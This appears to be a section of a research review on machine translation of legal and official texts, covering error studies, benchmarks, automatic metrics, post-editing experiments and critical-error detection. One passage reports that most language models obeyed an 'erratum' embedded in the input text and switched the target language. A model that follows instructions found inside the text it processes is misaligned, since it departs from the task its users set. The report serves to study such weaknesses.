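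One of ChatGPT's errors may have come from the prompt. ChatGPT left the names of two copyright directives in German, although EU directives have official names in every EU language. Riihimäki considers this a serious error, but her prompt had told the model not to translate directive numbers, heading details or "official references", and a directive's name could easily count as an official reference. DeepL translated the names, but its wording differs from the official Finnish. A reader could still identify both directives by their numbers, so neither version does much legal damage.

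### Does training on EU documents help?

eTranslation seems a natural choice for work on the AI Act. It draws on the EU's own collection of translated legislation, and universities and small businesses in the EU can use it as well as the institutions. Vigier-Moreno and Pérez-Macías expected this background to give it an advantage, but it made nearly twice as many errors as DeepL's American version. A likely reason is that the vocabulary of a Spanish criminal court is rare in EU legislation.

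*Gépi fordítómotorok teljesítményének vizsgálata különböző szaknyelvi szövegek alapján* (Borsiczki and Robin, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Yildiz in which DeepL did better than eTranslation on passages from legal texts, translated from French into German. Borsiczki and Robin compared Google Translate, DeepL, eTranslation and Globalese, a commercial engine, on nine texts translated from English into Hungarian. The texts, each 1,500 to 2,000 characters long, came from economics, social science and computing. None was a legal document, although the economics texts, which advise auditors on subjects such as tax and setting up companies, are close to compliance work. Google and DeepL performed better than the other two engines, which the researchers think need more training and more specialised material.

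*Testing ChatGPT's Capabilities as an English-Croatian Machine Translation System* (Jozić, 2024) compared eTranslation's finance engine with ChatGPT 3.5 on four paragraphs of the European Central Bank's September 2023 economic projections. This is not a legal text, but the bank's translators, like translators of laws, have to follow fixed terms and a house style. Two experienced revisers, who did not know which system had produced which text, corrected both texts to a publishable standard. Between them they made 80 different changes to eTranslation's output and 159 to ChatGPT's. On a scale of 1 to 10, they gave eTranslation 6 and 5, and ChatGPT 2 and 1.

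The finance engine was trained on texts that the bank's own Croatian translators had produced, so its training data was very similar to the test documents. ChatGPT 3.5, which is now an old model, had no such training. It translated "commodity" with a Croatian word that means "comfort", and it translated "pipeline" pressures, an economic term, as pressures in a physical pipeline. Training therefore seems to help a lot when the new text closely resembles the training documents. If that is true, eTranslation should do better on an EU guideline that quotes the AI Act than on a national court's order, but none of these studies tested this.

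Even the specialised engine made errors that would be serious in a law. The projections give a figure for inflation excluding food and energy, but eTranslation omitted the exclusion, so the figure appeared to cover all prices. In another sentence, inflation "will remain somewhat elevated", but in the Croatian translation profit margins stay high instead. Jozić suggests that this sentence was too long and complex for the system to identify its subject correctly. In a statute, similar errors could remove an exception or place a duty on the wrong party.

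### Which kinds of error are common

Three of the studies give counts that are similar enough to set side by side. Each row of the table describes one translation.

| Translation | Terms | Accuracy | Grammar and language | Style and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigier-Moreno and Pérez-Macías: DeepL, American English | 21 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 37 |
| Same order: DeepL, British English | 25 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 44 |
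| Same order: eTranslation | 30 | 29 | 7 | 5 | 71 |
| Same order: Google Translate | 35 | 21 | 9 | 7 | 72 |
| Riihimäki: ChatGPT 5.2 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 34 | 115 |
| Same press release: DeepL Next-Gen | 30 | 27 | 31 | 25 | 113 |
| Jozić: eTranslation (financial text) | 12 | 13 | 6 | 49 | 80 |
| Same projections: ChatGPT 3.5 (financial text) | 29 | 31 | 26 | 73 | 159 |

Terminology accounts for between 42% and 57% of the errors in the Spanish court order, but only 21% and 27% of those in the Finnish press release. The target language probably explains part of the difference. The systems make few grammatical mistakes in English, so most of the remaining errors are in the choice of terms. Finnish has many case endings and an unfamiliar word order, and at least one of the two translations showed traces of German in 37 of Riihimäki's 40 segments.

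In the share agreement that Quinci and Pontrandolfo examined, financial terms were translated better than legal terms in both languages, with 57% of the financial terms acceptable in Spanish and 50% in Italian. Financial vocabulary is much the same everywhere, whereas a legal term is often specific to one country's law. For the same reason, the technical vocabulary of an AI law may be translated more accurately than its legal vocabulary. A wrong legal term can also change who must comply. One of Wiesmann's systems translated "società di capitali", which covers corporations in general, as "Gesellschaften mit beschränkter Haftung", which covers only private limited companies. If a statute contained that error, its duties would no longer apply to large public companies.

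DeepL was more consistent than one might expect. Of the 42 terms and phrases that occurred more than once in Quinci and Pontrandolfo's study, it used a single translation for 36 in Spanish and 34 in Italian. It translated "Purchaser" the same way all 87 times and "Seller" all 73 times, in both languages. This is encouraging for laws that depend on defined roles such as "provider" and "deployer", although "purchaser" and "seller" are much more familiar words. Where DeepL was inconsistent, it translated badly. For example, "trial court" occurred 12 times in the Texas judgment and received four different Italian translations, none of them fully acceptable. Ten of the 12 were variants of "court of proof".

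Omissions are much rarer. Each translation of the Spanish court order had one to three, and omissions made up eight of the 224 errors, or just under 4%. The recorded examples are short. Besides the missing focus particle and the missing court, Wiesmann gives a Latin maxim meaning that nobody has to perform a contract for a party that has failed to perform its own side. The translation left out the first word, which refers to the party in default, so it said only that nobody has to perform. MateCat also left whole sentences untranslated, but it put visible markers around them, so readers would notice the gaps.

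Repetition errors are rare in the legal samples. Vigier-Moreno and Pérez-Macías list every type of error they found, and the list includes neither repetition nor addition. Wiesmann has one category for repeated words, such as "bei der bei der" ("in the in the"), and another for repeated letters, such as "CCTTUUUUU" for "CCTTUU", the Italian abbreviation for reports by court experts. Both are small versions of the loops described earlier, and a reader would notice them immediately.

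Another kind of repetition is more characteristic of legal texts. Drafters often join two words of similar meaning with "and" or "or", and a system may translate both with the same word. Wiesmann's statement of claim mentioned "vizi e difetti", two words for defects, and the German translation had "Mängeln und Mängeln" ("defects and defects"). In Quinci and Pontrandolfo's share agreement, "execution and performance" became "l'esecuzione e l'esecuzione". The German is only clumsy, but the Italian loses the legal distinction between signing a contract (execution) and carrying it out (performance), since "esecuzione" normally means performance. The AI Act contains similar groups of words, such as "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in its rule on the robustness of high-risk systems. If a system translated two of these with the same word, the rule would seem to cover one thing fewer.

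Register errors are as hard to count in legal documents as in the general tests described earlier. Style errors of all kinds made up only 13 of the 224 errors in the Spanish court order, but 49 of the 80 changes to eTranslation's text at the European Central Bank. The bank's revisers were enforcing a house style, whereas the court order only had to inform a defendant. Quinci and Pontrandolfo's broader category, which includes tone, register and regional variety, accounted for 10% of the errors in the power of attorney in Spanish and 30% in Italian.

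The boundary between register and terminology is also unclear. DeepL translated the German term for a court injunction as "kielto", an everyday Finnish word for a ban, where a lawyer would write "kieltomääräys". Riihimäki treats this as a wrong term, but it could just as well be a shift to a less formal register.

### Limits of the counts

The error totals from 2021 and 2026 do not show whether machine translation has become worse, because the 2021 test was into English, the two 2026 tests were into Finnish, and the annotators differed in what they counted. DeepL's American English version of the Spanish order had about 42 errors per 1,000 source words in 2021. In 2026, ChatGPT 5.2 had about 96 and DeepL Next-Gen about 94. Riihimäki marked a good deal of unidiomatic phrasing that another annotator might have let pass. If we count only errors above the lowest severity, the figures are about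 25 for the old DeepL, 16 for ChatGPT and 23 for the new DeepL. Even these are not a fair comparison, since the languages still differ and the two schemes define a major error differently.

A study's results depend on which parts of a text the researchers examine. Quinci and Pontrandolfo selected expressions because they were difficult, so their figure of 51.5% unacceptable translations for the Italian judgment does not apply to its ordinary sentences. This method can also hardly detect omissions, because a clause containing none of the selected expressions could be missing without affecting the result.

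A single annotator's judgments can also decide which system scores better. Riihimäki compared the output with her own Finnish translation, and she acknowledges that she may have marked acceptable alternatives as errors. ChatGPT received 231 penalty points and DeepL received 285. If a second annotator regraded three of ChatGPT's 17 major errors as critical, its penalty would rise to 291 points and DeepL would have the better result.

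In Jozić's study, two expert revisers agreed on only 37 of the 80 changes (46%) made to eTranslation's text. They agreed on 10 of the 13 accuracy errors but on only 17 of the 49 points of style. For ChatGPT's much worse text, they agreed on 76% of all changes. Serious errors are easier to agree on than matters of taste, so error counts may become less reliable as systems improve and make fewer serious errors.

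Small samples make rare errors especially hard to measure. In the Spanish court order, DeepL's American version had one omission and its British version had three. If omissions occur independently of each other, one omission is compatible with a true average of anywhere from almost zero to about 5.6 in a document of this length. Three are compatible with an average from 0.6 to 8.8. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the counts do not show that one version is safer. Finding no error of a certain kind proves little either. Suppose a system reverses a rule in one sentence out of 50. The chance that a text of 24 full sentences, the length of the press release, contains no such error is:

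0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62

A researcher would therefore usually miss this fault, even though the system would reverse about 20 rules in a law of 1,000 sentences.

Most of these studies also can't establish that people would have done better, because few of them marked a human translation by the same rules. Riihimäki did check her own Finnish version, which she made by correcting a 2023 ChatGPT draft, and found two major errors, a wrong reference and an imprecise term. Quinci and Pontrandolfo describe a 2021 study in which Vicent Briva-Iglesias compared DeepL's English-to-Spanish translation of company contracts with the work of three final-year students. About half of the errors on both sides came from inaccurate words, including some omissions. The students used terms more consistently, but DeepL chose better ones and its translation was better overall.

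## Benchmarks of legal translation

A benchmark is a fixed set of texts for testing any number of systems. Those for legal translation contain thousands of passages, each with a professional translation for comparison. Their size makes them much less likely to miss a rare error than the small annotated samples described above. Because nobody can read so much output for every system, software does most of the scoring, and it often misses the errors that matter most in a law.

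### How software marks a translation

BLEU, an early score that is still common, measures overlap with the professional translation, which researchers call the reference. It takes the words of the machine translation, and its runs of two, three and four words, and calculates what fraction of each also occurs in the reference. The score combines the four fractions (p₁ to p₄) and subtracts something if the translation is too short:

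BLEU = 100 × brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Suppose the reference is a ban of 30 words, and a system reproduces it exactly except for a "not" in the middle.

| Length of run | Runs in the translation | Runs also in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 29 | 29 |
| 2 words | 28 | 27 |
| 3 words | 27 | 25 |
| 4 words | 26 | 23 |

The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 30/29), or 0.966, and the score is about 91 out of 100. Another system might keep the "not" but replace three widely separated words with perfect synonyms. Its fractions would be 27/30, 23/29, 19/28 and 15/27, and its score would be about 72. The translation that removes the ban scores 19 points higher than the correct one. Researchers usually calculate BLEU for a whole test set at once, where a single missing "not" makes no visible difference.

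Penalising synonyms makes more sense for laws than for most texts, because a translator who writes "supplier" for the defined term "provider" makes a mistake. But BLEU penalises a harmless change in wording just as heavily. A related score, chrF, compares runs of characters instead of words, which suits languages with many word endings.

COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It predicts the rating a person would give from the source, the translation and the reference, so a translation can score well even if it uses synonyms for words in the reference. A later version, XCOMET, also marks the words it classifies as errors. As Almaghout and colleagues point out, such networks are less reliable for languages and subjects missing from their training data.

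Researchers also use large language models to judge translations. GEMBA-MQM prompts a model to list the errors by type and severity, as a human MQM annotator would, and calculates a score from them. The model needs no special training for this, but it may favour its own translations.

### Swiss laws and court decisions

*SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 180,000 aligned passages from Swiss federal laws, Supreme Court press releases and headnotes, the official summaries of landmark decisions. The laws exist in German, French and Italian, and some also in Romansh and English. The researchers tested systems released by early 2025, including OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MADLAD-400, an open translation system. They also retrained small open models on the Swiss texts.

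Co-authors with Swiss law degrees then scored 200 translations from 0 to 100 for completeness and accuracy, with two scorers per translation. The table compares their average scores for laws with two automatic scores for the same translations.

| System | Legal experts | XCOMET | GEMBA-MQM (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6 | 93.3 | 88.9 |
| o1 | 89.9 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
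| Qwen2.5-32B, retrained | 85.7 | 88.0 | 81.8 |
| MADLAD-400-7B | 83.8 | 89.4 | 88.6 |

The experts rated Claude 11 points higher than MADLAD, but GPT-4o gave the two almost the same score and ranked o1 first. On the full set of test laws, the retrained Qwen model had a higher chrF score, which measures overlap with the reference, than Claude (76.9 against 73.2), probably because it had learned the official phrasing, but the experts rated it nine points lower.

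Niklaus and colleagues also built their own judge, which deducts points much as the experts did. The correlation between its scores and the experts' was 0.53 (1 would be perfect), a modest improvement on XCOMET's 0.48. On laws, however, it gave its highest score to MADLAD, which the experts had put last. The gaps between its top scores were small, but a law firm that relied on this ranking might well choose a poor system.

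The experts' scores are also an imperfect standard. Two experts gave the same translation an identical score in almost half of cases, but in 8% they differed by 30 points or more. They agreed more about laws than about headnotes, which are longer and leave more room for interpretation.

The test set probably makes legal translation look easier than it is. Shorter laws were preferred to save time and money, and most of the test items are single paragraphs. A system that translates a defined term one way in Article 3 and another in Article 26 may therefore lose few points. The reference translations are also official versions that the Swiss government publishes online, so a language model may have been trained on them.

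The most recent results on these laws come from *Reasoning Before Translation* (An, Jungo and colleagues, 2026), which used about 18,100 sentence pairs. OpenAI's o3 did best on every metric, with 85.9 on COMET, but the worst of the six commercial models tested still scored 84.2. Mistral-Small scored 84.4 and cost $0.15 per million output tokens, compared with $8 for o3. These models date from July 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover the leading systems of late 2026.

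An and colleagues also retrained three small models, including two from the newer Qwen3.5 family. Small models are useful to authorities and law firms that want to keep confidential documents on their own computers. The best method, which rewarded high chrF scores, brought Google's Gemma 3 12B to just below OpenAI's o4-mini. But a missing "not" hardly lowers chrF, so this training does little to discourage the worst legal errors. The researchers limited the length of the training examples because very long inputs could make Qwen models repeat themselves.

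Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, have had mixed results in legal translation, though they might be expected to handle conditions and exceptions better. In the Swiss test, o3 beat GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, but o4-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than GPT-4o on chrF and COMET. *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of model in 15 subject areas, with DeepSeek-V3 marking the errors. On German legal texts translated into English, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an average penalty of 3.55, its reasoning version 3.69 and o3-mini 4.59. Ye and colleagues suspect that reasoning models prioritize a plausible meaning over the prescribed term. They add that some wording that lowered these models' BLEU scores was correct.

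### Hong Kong judgments

By the handover to China in 1997, Hong Kong's government had translated all 514 of its ordinances into Chinese. Most of its case law still exists only in English, and in 2003 the judiciary called translating every judgment "unnecessary, unrealistic and not cost-effective". Sin, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Solving the Unsolvable* that machine translation solves the problem of volume. They built a system in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 translates, another marks the errors and a third corrects them.

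The test used the 200 paragraphs of one judgment of the Court of Final Appeal. The translator alone scored 0.22 on XCOMET (here on a scale from 0 to 1), but 0.84 when its instructions included five neighbouring paragraphs with their translations. Adding the other two roles, also with examples, raised the score only to 0.87. Most of the improvement therefore came from the examples, which is encouraging for anyone who has approved translations of related documents.

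One result casts doubt on the XCOMET scores. When the corrector had no examples, the translation scored 0.844 if GPT-3.5 marked the errors, 0.829 if an expert in legal translation marked them, and 0.833 if no one did. The expert is unlikely to have been worse than GPT-3.5 at finding errors, so either the corrector made poor use of the expert's notes or the XCOMET scores did not reflect the improvements.

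*TransLaw* (Xuan and Kit, 2026) extended this approach to seven roles, including separate checks of meaning, terms, citations and style, and added term lookup in the Department of Justice's official glossary. The data consist of 344 judgments from 1997 to 2022, with 11,099 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. Xuan and Kit tested 13 models, all now old, and every one did better in the system than alone. GPT-4o rose from 69.4 to 85.1 on XCOMET. ChatLaw, a specialised legal model, did worse than most of the general models. For Qwen-14B, the whole system added 16 points, and removing the glossary reduced that gain by about five.

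Ten certified legal translators then used anonymous evaluation sheets to compare three translations of the judgment that Sin and colleagues had used: one by GPT-4o alone, one by GPT-4o within TransLaw, and the official human translation. TransLaw scored highest for accuracy, and the human translation scored highest for coherence and style. This is good evidence that a well-organised system can match professional accuracy, although it comes from a single judgment whose official translation was already public.

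Sin and colleagues point out that that official translation uses two different terms for "judgment", neither of which is the official term. A system that follows the official glossary will therefore lose points on any score that measures overlap with that translation.

The translators' marks on a sample passage show how small the errors can be. TransLaw turned "anti-China forces" into "some anti-China forces", and an extra "some" in a statute could narrow a rule. The translators also marked an omission where both machine versions had apparently left out "Moreover", although the official translation leaves it out too.

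Xuan and Kit estimate that a professional would charge $1,390 to translate an 11,585-word judgment. TransLaw translates it for $0.35, or about $464 with professional editing. Almost all of the $464 pays for the editing, so a client who wants to save more would have to cut the editing that catches errors.

### What still defeats newer systems

The Last Translation Benchmark covers models from 2026, though it is not a legal test. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 difficult inputs, mostly short texts, in 109 languages from 260 contributors. Each contributor supplied a correct translation and one or more rules that a good translation must satisfy, such as "the word for 'paper' must not mean the material". A language model then checked every translation against the rules. The organisers accepted an input only if nearly all the systems on their platform, usually eight out of ten,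 failed it.

Low pass rates are therefore a result of the benchmark's design. On a selection of 911 texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed between 37% and 44%, depending on which model checked the translations. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% to 36%, and Google Translate passed less than 4%. The texts average only 19 words, and many depend on metaphors, slang or jokes, which are rare in laws, so a model that fails most of them may still translate a typical statute well.

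Some of the failures have legal counterparts. Most systems translated an academic "paper" into German as "Papier", the material, which is the same kind of mistake as translating the Spanish "auto" as "car" when it means a court order. A Latin oracle leaves open whether a soldier will return from war or die in it, but most models' translations gave only one reading. Legislators sometimes leave a provision ambiguous on purpose, and a translator who removes the ambiguity decides a question that the courts should decide.

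Another input began with a bracketed "erratum" stating that the target language should be Japanese, although the task was to translate into French. Most language models followed the note and wrote Japanese, while Google Translate translated the note. Amending acts and corrigenda consist largely of instructions to replace one phrase with another, so a language model might carry out these instructions instead of translating them, though this is an inference that nobody tested here.

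The models could avoid most of these traps when the instructions described them. When Zouhar and colleagues included the contributors' rules in the instructions, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. Rules that the models wrote for themselves raised it only to 13%. Some of the contributors' rules nearly state the answer, so the 90% overstates the models' ability. Still, a translator of the AI Act would probably gain more from giving the model a list of specific traps, such as the two German words for "deployer" and "operator", than from telling it to be careful.

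The benchmark also exposed a weakness in model judges, which can evidently miss the same traps they mistranslate. Six language models rated the translations without seeing the rules, and all six gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a higher average than the correct human translations. People who rated a sample of 317 inputs gave the human translations 81 points and Gemini 77. After reading the rules, they gave 91 and 68.

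### Whether language models can mark errors reliably

Almaghout and colleagues measured how well four language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) can replace human annotators. The models received much the same instructions as the people. The table shows how closely two annotators agreed in marking overlapping words as the same type of error in English–German and Chinese–English translations. A score of 1 means full agreement.

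| Type of error | Two people | A person and the best model | A person and the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best model did as well as a second person on mistranslations, but every model did worse on omissions, which is a serious handicap for legal work. People also often disagreed, so the models' low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the task.

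The models failed almost completely on one task because they did not follow an instruction to give zero to any translation in the wrong language or variety. Human annotators gave zero to the translations described earlier that were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, but the models gave them high scores because they were otherwise accurate. A model judge might similarly approve a translation for Switzerland that uses Germany's legal terms.

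In a second collection, the researchers compared overall scores in 44 combinations of language pair and subject. Depending on the model, people agreed with each other significantly better than with the model in 20 to 32 combinations, and significantly worse in three to eight. None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026, and two ran with reasoning switched off, so better judges may exist. The models' scores are still useful for checking the annotators' work. For Hindi and Thai, Gemini's scores agreed much better with one round of human annotation than with the other, which suggests that one of the rounds was faulty.

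### Languages with little data

The systems that Niklaus and colleagues tested did about equally well in every direction between German, French and Italian. o1 and Claude also translated well from Romansh, which has fewer than 50,000 speakers in Switzerland, but every model did worse when translating into it, sometimes much worse. A company that uses a model to read a law in a small language therefore takes a smaller risk than an authority that uses one to publish a law in that language.

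Translations from English also scored lower than those from the three main Swiss languages, even though English has the most training data. The English versions of Swiss laws are not binding, and the lawyers on the team found them less precise, so a low score can result from a poor source text rather than the translation system.

In *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation*, Singh, Boyshana and colleagues (2026) studied a language with much less legal text. About 830,000 people speak Mizo, mainly in the Indian state of Mizoram, whose high court issues its rulings in English. Professional translators translated complete judgments from that court and India's Supreme Court into Mizo, producing 13,168 sentence pairs. Retraining NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta, on most of these pairs raised its BLEU score on 1,000 others from 20.3 to 27.5.

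The score was highest for sentences with abbreviations (34.1) and names of statutes (32.2), which a system can often copy from the English. It was lowest for sentences with legal terms (19.7), where the system has to find a Mizo word. Mizo translators keep "court" in English almost every time but "accused" in only about 9% of cases, and the system had not learned when to do which. In 230 test segments with legal terms, the researchers found these differences from the human version:

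| Difference from the human translation | Segments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English term kept where the translator used Mizo | 50 | 21.7% |
| Mizo term used where the translator kept English | 19 | 8.3% |
| Mizo word that changes the legal meaning | 5 | 2.2% |
| Whole segment left in English | 4 | 1.7% |
| Text cut off or left out | 2 | 0.9% |

The 21.7% figure measures departures from one translator's choices, and some readers may accept the English word. A reader who knows no English at least notices that something is missing. The five changes of meaning are rarer but more harmful. In one, "accused" became a Mizo word for "troublemaker", which presumes guilt. Elsewhere in the test, "District Councils" became "District Council", which could refer to a different body.

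Singh and colleagues tested only a small version of NLLB-200, which dates from 2022, so their figures don't show how well a current language model would translate the same judgments. Finding out would require competent annotators, who are scarce or inconsistent for small languages. Almaghout and colleagues compared ratings of translations from English into Maasai, an East African language, and found very low agreement both among people and between people and models.

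## Whether people and software catch the errors

The usual safeguard against translation errors is a person who checks the machine's output. In two experiments with legal documents, machine translations corrected by a person were, on average, at least as good as translations written from scratch. But the average can be good even when a translation omits an exception, and in studies that tracked individual errors, trained reviewers left many of them in the text.

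### Post-editing compared with translating from scratch

Killman and Rodríguez-Castro (2022), in *Post-editing vs. translating in the legal context*, gave 26 translators two English passages of about 250 words: a workplace drug and alcohol policy and an order for release from custody. Each participant translated one passage into Spanish from scratch and post-edited Google Translate's version of the other. They could look up anything online except another machine translation. For 22 of the participants, a certified grader marked both texts using the American Translators Association's exam criteria, under which a lower score is better. The grader did not know which text had begun as machine output.

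| Average per passage | Post-edited | From scratch | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 14.5 | 22.9 | 0.005 |
| Penalty score | 21.9 | 34.7 | 0.006 |
| Minutes | 56.6 | 67.1 | 0.07 |

Post-editing cut the number of errors by 37%. It also appeared to save ten minutes, but this is less certain, because a difference of that size would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. Neither experience nor professional credentials made a significant difference to quality.

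The experiment used Google's statistical system shortly before a neural one replaced it. The statistical system's mistakes were easy to see. Of the 26 translators, 24 agreed that the output contained grammar errors, and 15 agreed that words were missing. Today's output is smoother, so reviewers see fewer obvious signs of error.

Rodríguez and Jiménez-Crespo, in *Machine translation for language access in government settings*, tested newer systems on government legal documents, also from English into Spanish. Twenty-seven professional translators translated from scratch, post-edited output from DeepL, Google Translate and GPT-4, and rated quality using a version of MQM, while software logged their keystrokes. Post-editing was significantly faster than translating from scratch, and overall quality was similar. GPT-4's output scored higher than DeepL's or Google Translate's. Unlike Killman and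 Rodríguez-Castro, Rodríguez and Jiménez-Crespo did not find that post-editing improved quality, but average quality was not a reason to prefer translation from scratch in either experiment.

### Why reviewers miss errors

A translation often still makes sense after an omission, so a reviewer who reads only for sense can miss it. To find it, the reviewer has to check each phrase of the source against the translation, which is slow and tempting to skip when the translation reads well. A person who does not know the source language cannot do this. They can look for contradictions within the translation, or run the source through another system and compare the results, but both systems may leave out the same words.

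In the Spanish passages, whether post-editors caught an error depended heavily on whether it looked wrong. Killman and Rodríguez-Castro list five poor translations of legal phrases in Google's output. All the post-editors rejected the one that stood out, "convicta" (a convicted woman) for "upon conviction". Each of the other four was missed by at least one post-editor, including "usuarios", a general word for users, in a passage about drug users. Two participants finished in under half an hour with passing scores, but errors from the machine accounted for at least half the points they lost.

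*Quality and usability of free online machine translation tools* (Ziobro, 2026), a master's thesis from Vienna, allows a more direct comparison. Ziobro used the free versions of DeepL and ChatGPT to translate an American divorce judgment into Polish, and six sworn translators flagged and corrected the errors. Each translator received one half from each system. Translators A, B and C worked on identical output, as did D, E and F, so differences in flagging and correction within a group come from the reviewers.

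| Translator | Errors flagged in DeepL's half (major ones) | Errors flagged in ChatGPT's half (major ones) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (3) | 22 (5) |
| B | 33 (7) | 41 (14) |
| C | 32 (16) | 35 (13) |
| D | 4 (2) | 17 (12) |
| E | 28 (1) | 33 (11) |
| F | 47 (19) | 50 (13) |

All six flagged more errors in ChatGPT's half, and no text met the editing software's quality threshold. Ziobro concludes that raw output from these tools tends to be insufficient for legal texts. But whether a text passes depends on the errors a reviewer flags, so an inattentive reviewer makes a translation look better.

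Some of the variation is a matter of taste, since F flagged many points of style. But D, E and F also disagreed about major errors, with counts of 2, 1 and 19 for the same half. In one sentence, the machine left out "discharge" and "hold harmless", which release someone from liability and protect them from claims. Only F restored them. Elsewhere the machine changed "non-innocent party" to "innocent party" in Polish, and Ziobro credits two of the three with spotting it. In another sentence, the translation said that people accepted the judgment "through his or her fault" rather than voluntarily, and she credits only F with pointing that out.

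The reviewers also added errors. E turned a court order that divides a pension into one about maintenance payments, and D kept editing the judgment as if it were a settlement agreement. D also thought ChatGPT's half was better, despite flagging four times as many errors in it. Ziobro also recorded editing times, but the translators worked unsupervised and nobody translated the judgment from scratch, so the times cannot show whether post-editing was quicker.

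### How many errors survive review

The best source for a count of missed errors is *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026), a small study of an economic text. Twenty translation students post-edited ChatGPT's Spanish version of a 127-word German news item about inflation. The researchers identified 67 errors across the students' copies of the machine output. The students corrected 37, left 23 in place and replaced seven with a different error. They also turned 28 correct passages into incorrect ones. The edited texts therefore contained 58 errors (23 + 7 + 28), only nine fewer than the raw output.

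The students were better at correcting form than meaning. They corrected seven errors of punctuation and formatting, but only three errors of tense, leaving nine. They corrected two errors of meaning and left three. Mihalache and Varela Salinas recommend two separate passes, the first for meaning and terms and the second for style and punctuation. This seems sensible for laws too, because a reviewer who polishes the sentences first may make a wrong one more convincing.

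Professionals would probably do better, since the students had only intermediate German and little experience of post-editing. The totals also come from just 12 of the students. The study records nothing for the other eight and does not fully explain why. Accogli's *La posedición en el aula de traducción jurídica* reports better results with legal texts in Spanish and Italian. After a short workshop, students detected most errors of agreement and logic, as well as less obvious ones, which Accogli attributes to their critical attitude towards machine translation.

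Knowledge of the subject may matter as much as knowledge of languages. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared how language-technology researchers and translators edited French machine translations of scientific abstracts. They found significant differences between the two groups, particularly in the accuracy of terms and in fluency, and they stress the importance of subject knowledge. The study included only four translators, and the language-technology researchers had an unusual advantage because they were encouraged to edit abstracts of their own papers. Still, an engineer who knows how an AI system works might notice a wrong technical condition in its translated manual that a translator would accept.

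*Post-editing of machine translation output in the training of legal translators*, a dissertation on contracts, reports that students on a postgraduate course in legal translation produced better translations after a series of post-editing exercises, while those on a general master's course produced worse ones. Professional translation experience made improvement more likely, but a background in law did not. A lawyer who signs off a machine translation may therefore need practice in checking translations as well as knowledge of the law.

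### Highlighting suspicious words

Software can direct a reviewer's attention by highlighting words that are probably wrong. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 42 professionals in *QE4PE*. In the main experiment, 24 of them post-edited a neural system's Italian or Dutch translations of English texts. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights based on XCOMET, the translation system's own uncertainty, or corrections that earlier translators had agreed on.

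The researchers also planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed negations and changed numbers, and all three kinds of highlighting marked most of them. But no kind made the editors consistently faster. Compared with their own speed without highlights, two-thirds of the editors who had used them were up to three times faster on social media posts but up to twice as slow on medical abstracts. Legal text is probably more like the abstracts. Highlights on the translation also cannot mark a clause that the translation omits, which limits their use for legal work.

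### How software detects critical errors

Another approach is to have software decide whether each sentence contains a serious error. *How Small Can You Go?* (2025) describes critical error detection as a search for mistakes that alter meaning, such as hallucinations, mismatched names and reversed negations. With a language model, it works like this:

1. A program pairs each source sentence with its translation.
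2. The model receives the pair and an instruction that defines a critical error.
3. The model answers with one of two labels, "error" or "no error".
4. The program may ask three times and take the majority answer.
5. A person reviews the sentences labelled "error".

Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested this from English into German on three collections with known errors. In the collection called SynCED-EnDe, half of the translations contain an error, and many of the errors are artificial. The table gives the F1 score for critical errors, which combines the errors caught with the false alarms and the misses:

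F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + misses)

| Model | WMT-21 | WMT-22 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short instruction | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short instruction | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, retrained for the task | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| XLM-R-large, an older type of network | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The high scores on SynCED-EnDe are a poor guide to ordinary use. On WMT-21, which has subtler changes of meaning, GPT-4o appears from its scores to have misjudged about a third of the sentences. Retraining helped most on WMT-22, but about 90% of the retraining examples came from the same collection as that test, so the retrained model might do much worse on a statute.

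Chopra and colleagues do not report false alarms and misses separately, but both can be estimated for WMT-22. The test contained 17,280 translations, of which 951 had a critical error. GPT-4o's published scores are consistent with about 920 errors caught, 30 missed and 1,700 false alarms. By this estimate, it caught nearly all the errors, but about two-thirds of its alarms were false.

At those rates, a detector would flag about 210 sentences in a 2,000-sentence law with two critical errors, probably including both errors. Checking 210 sentences is much less work than checking 2,000, so even a detector with many false alarms could be useful. But a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may also dismiss a real error.

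The instruction can change this balance. One version was to choose "no error" when uncertain. With it, the F1 score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on WMT-21 fell from 0.55 to 0.17 for critical errors and rose slightly for acceptable translations, as happens when a checker approves almost everything. GPT-4o improved slightly with a similar instruction, so the effect depends on the model. Instructing the model to flag a sentence when in doubt would make more sense for a binding text, where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

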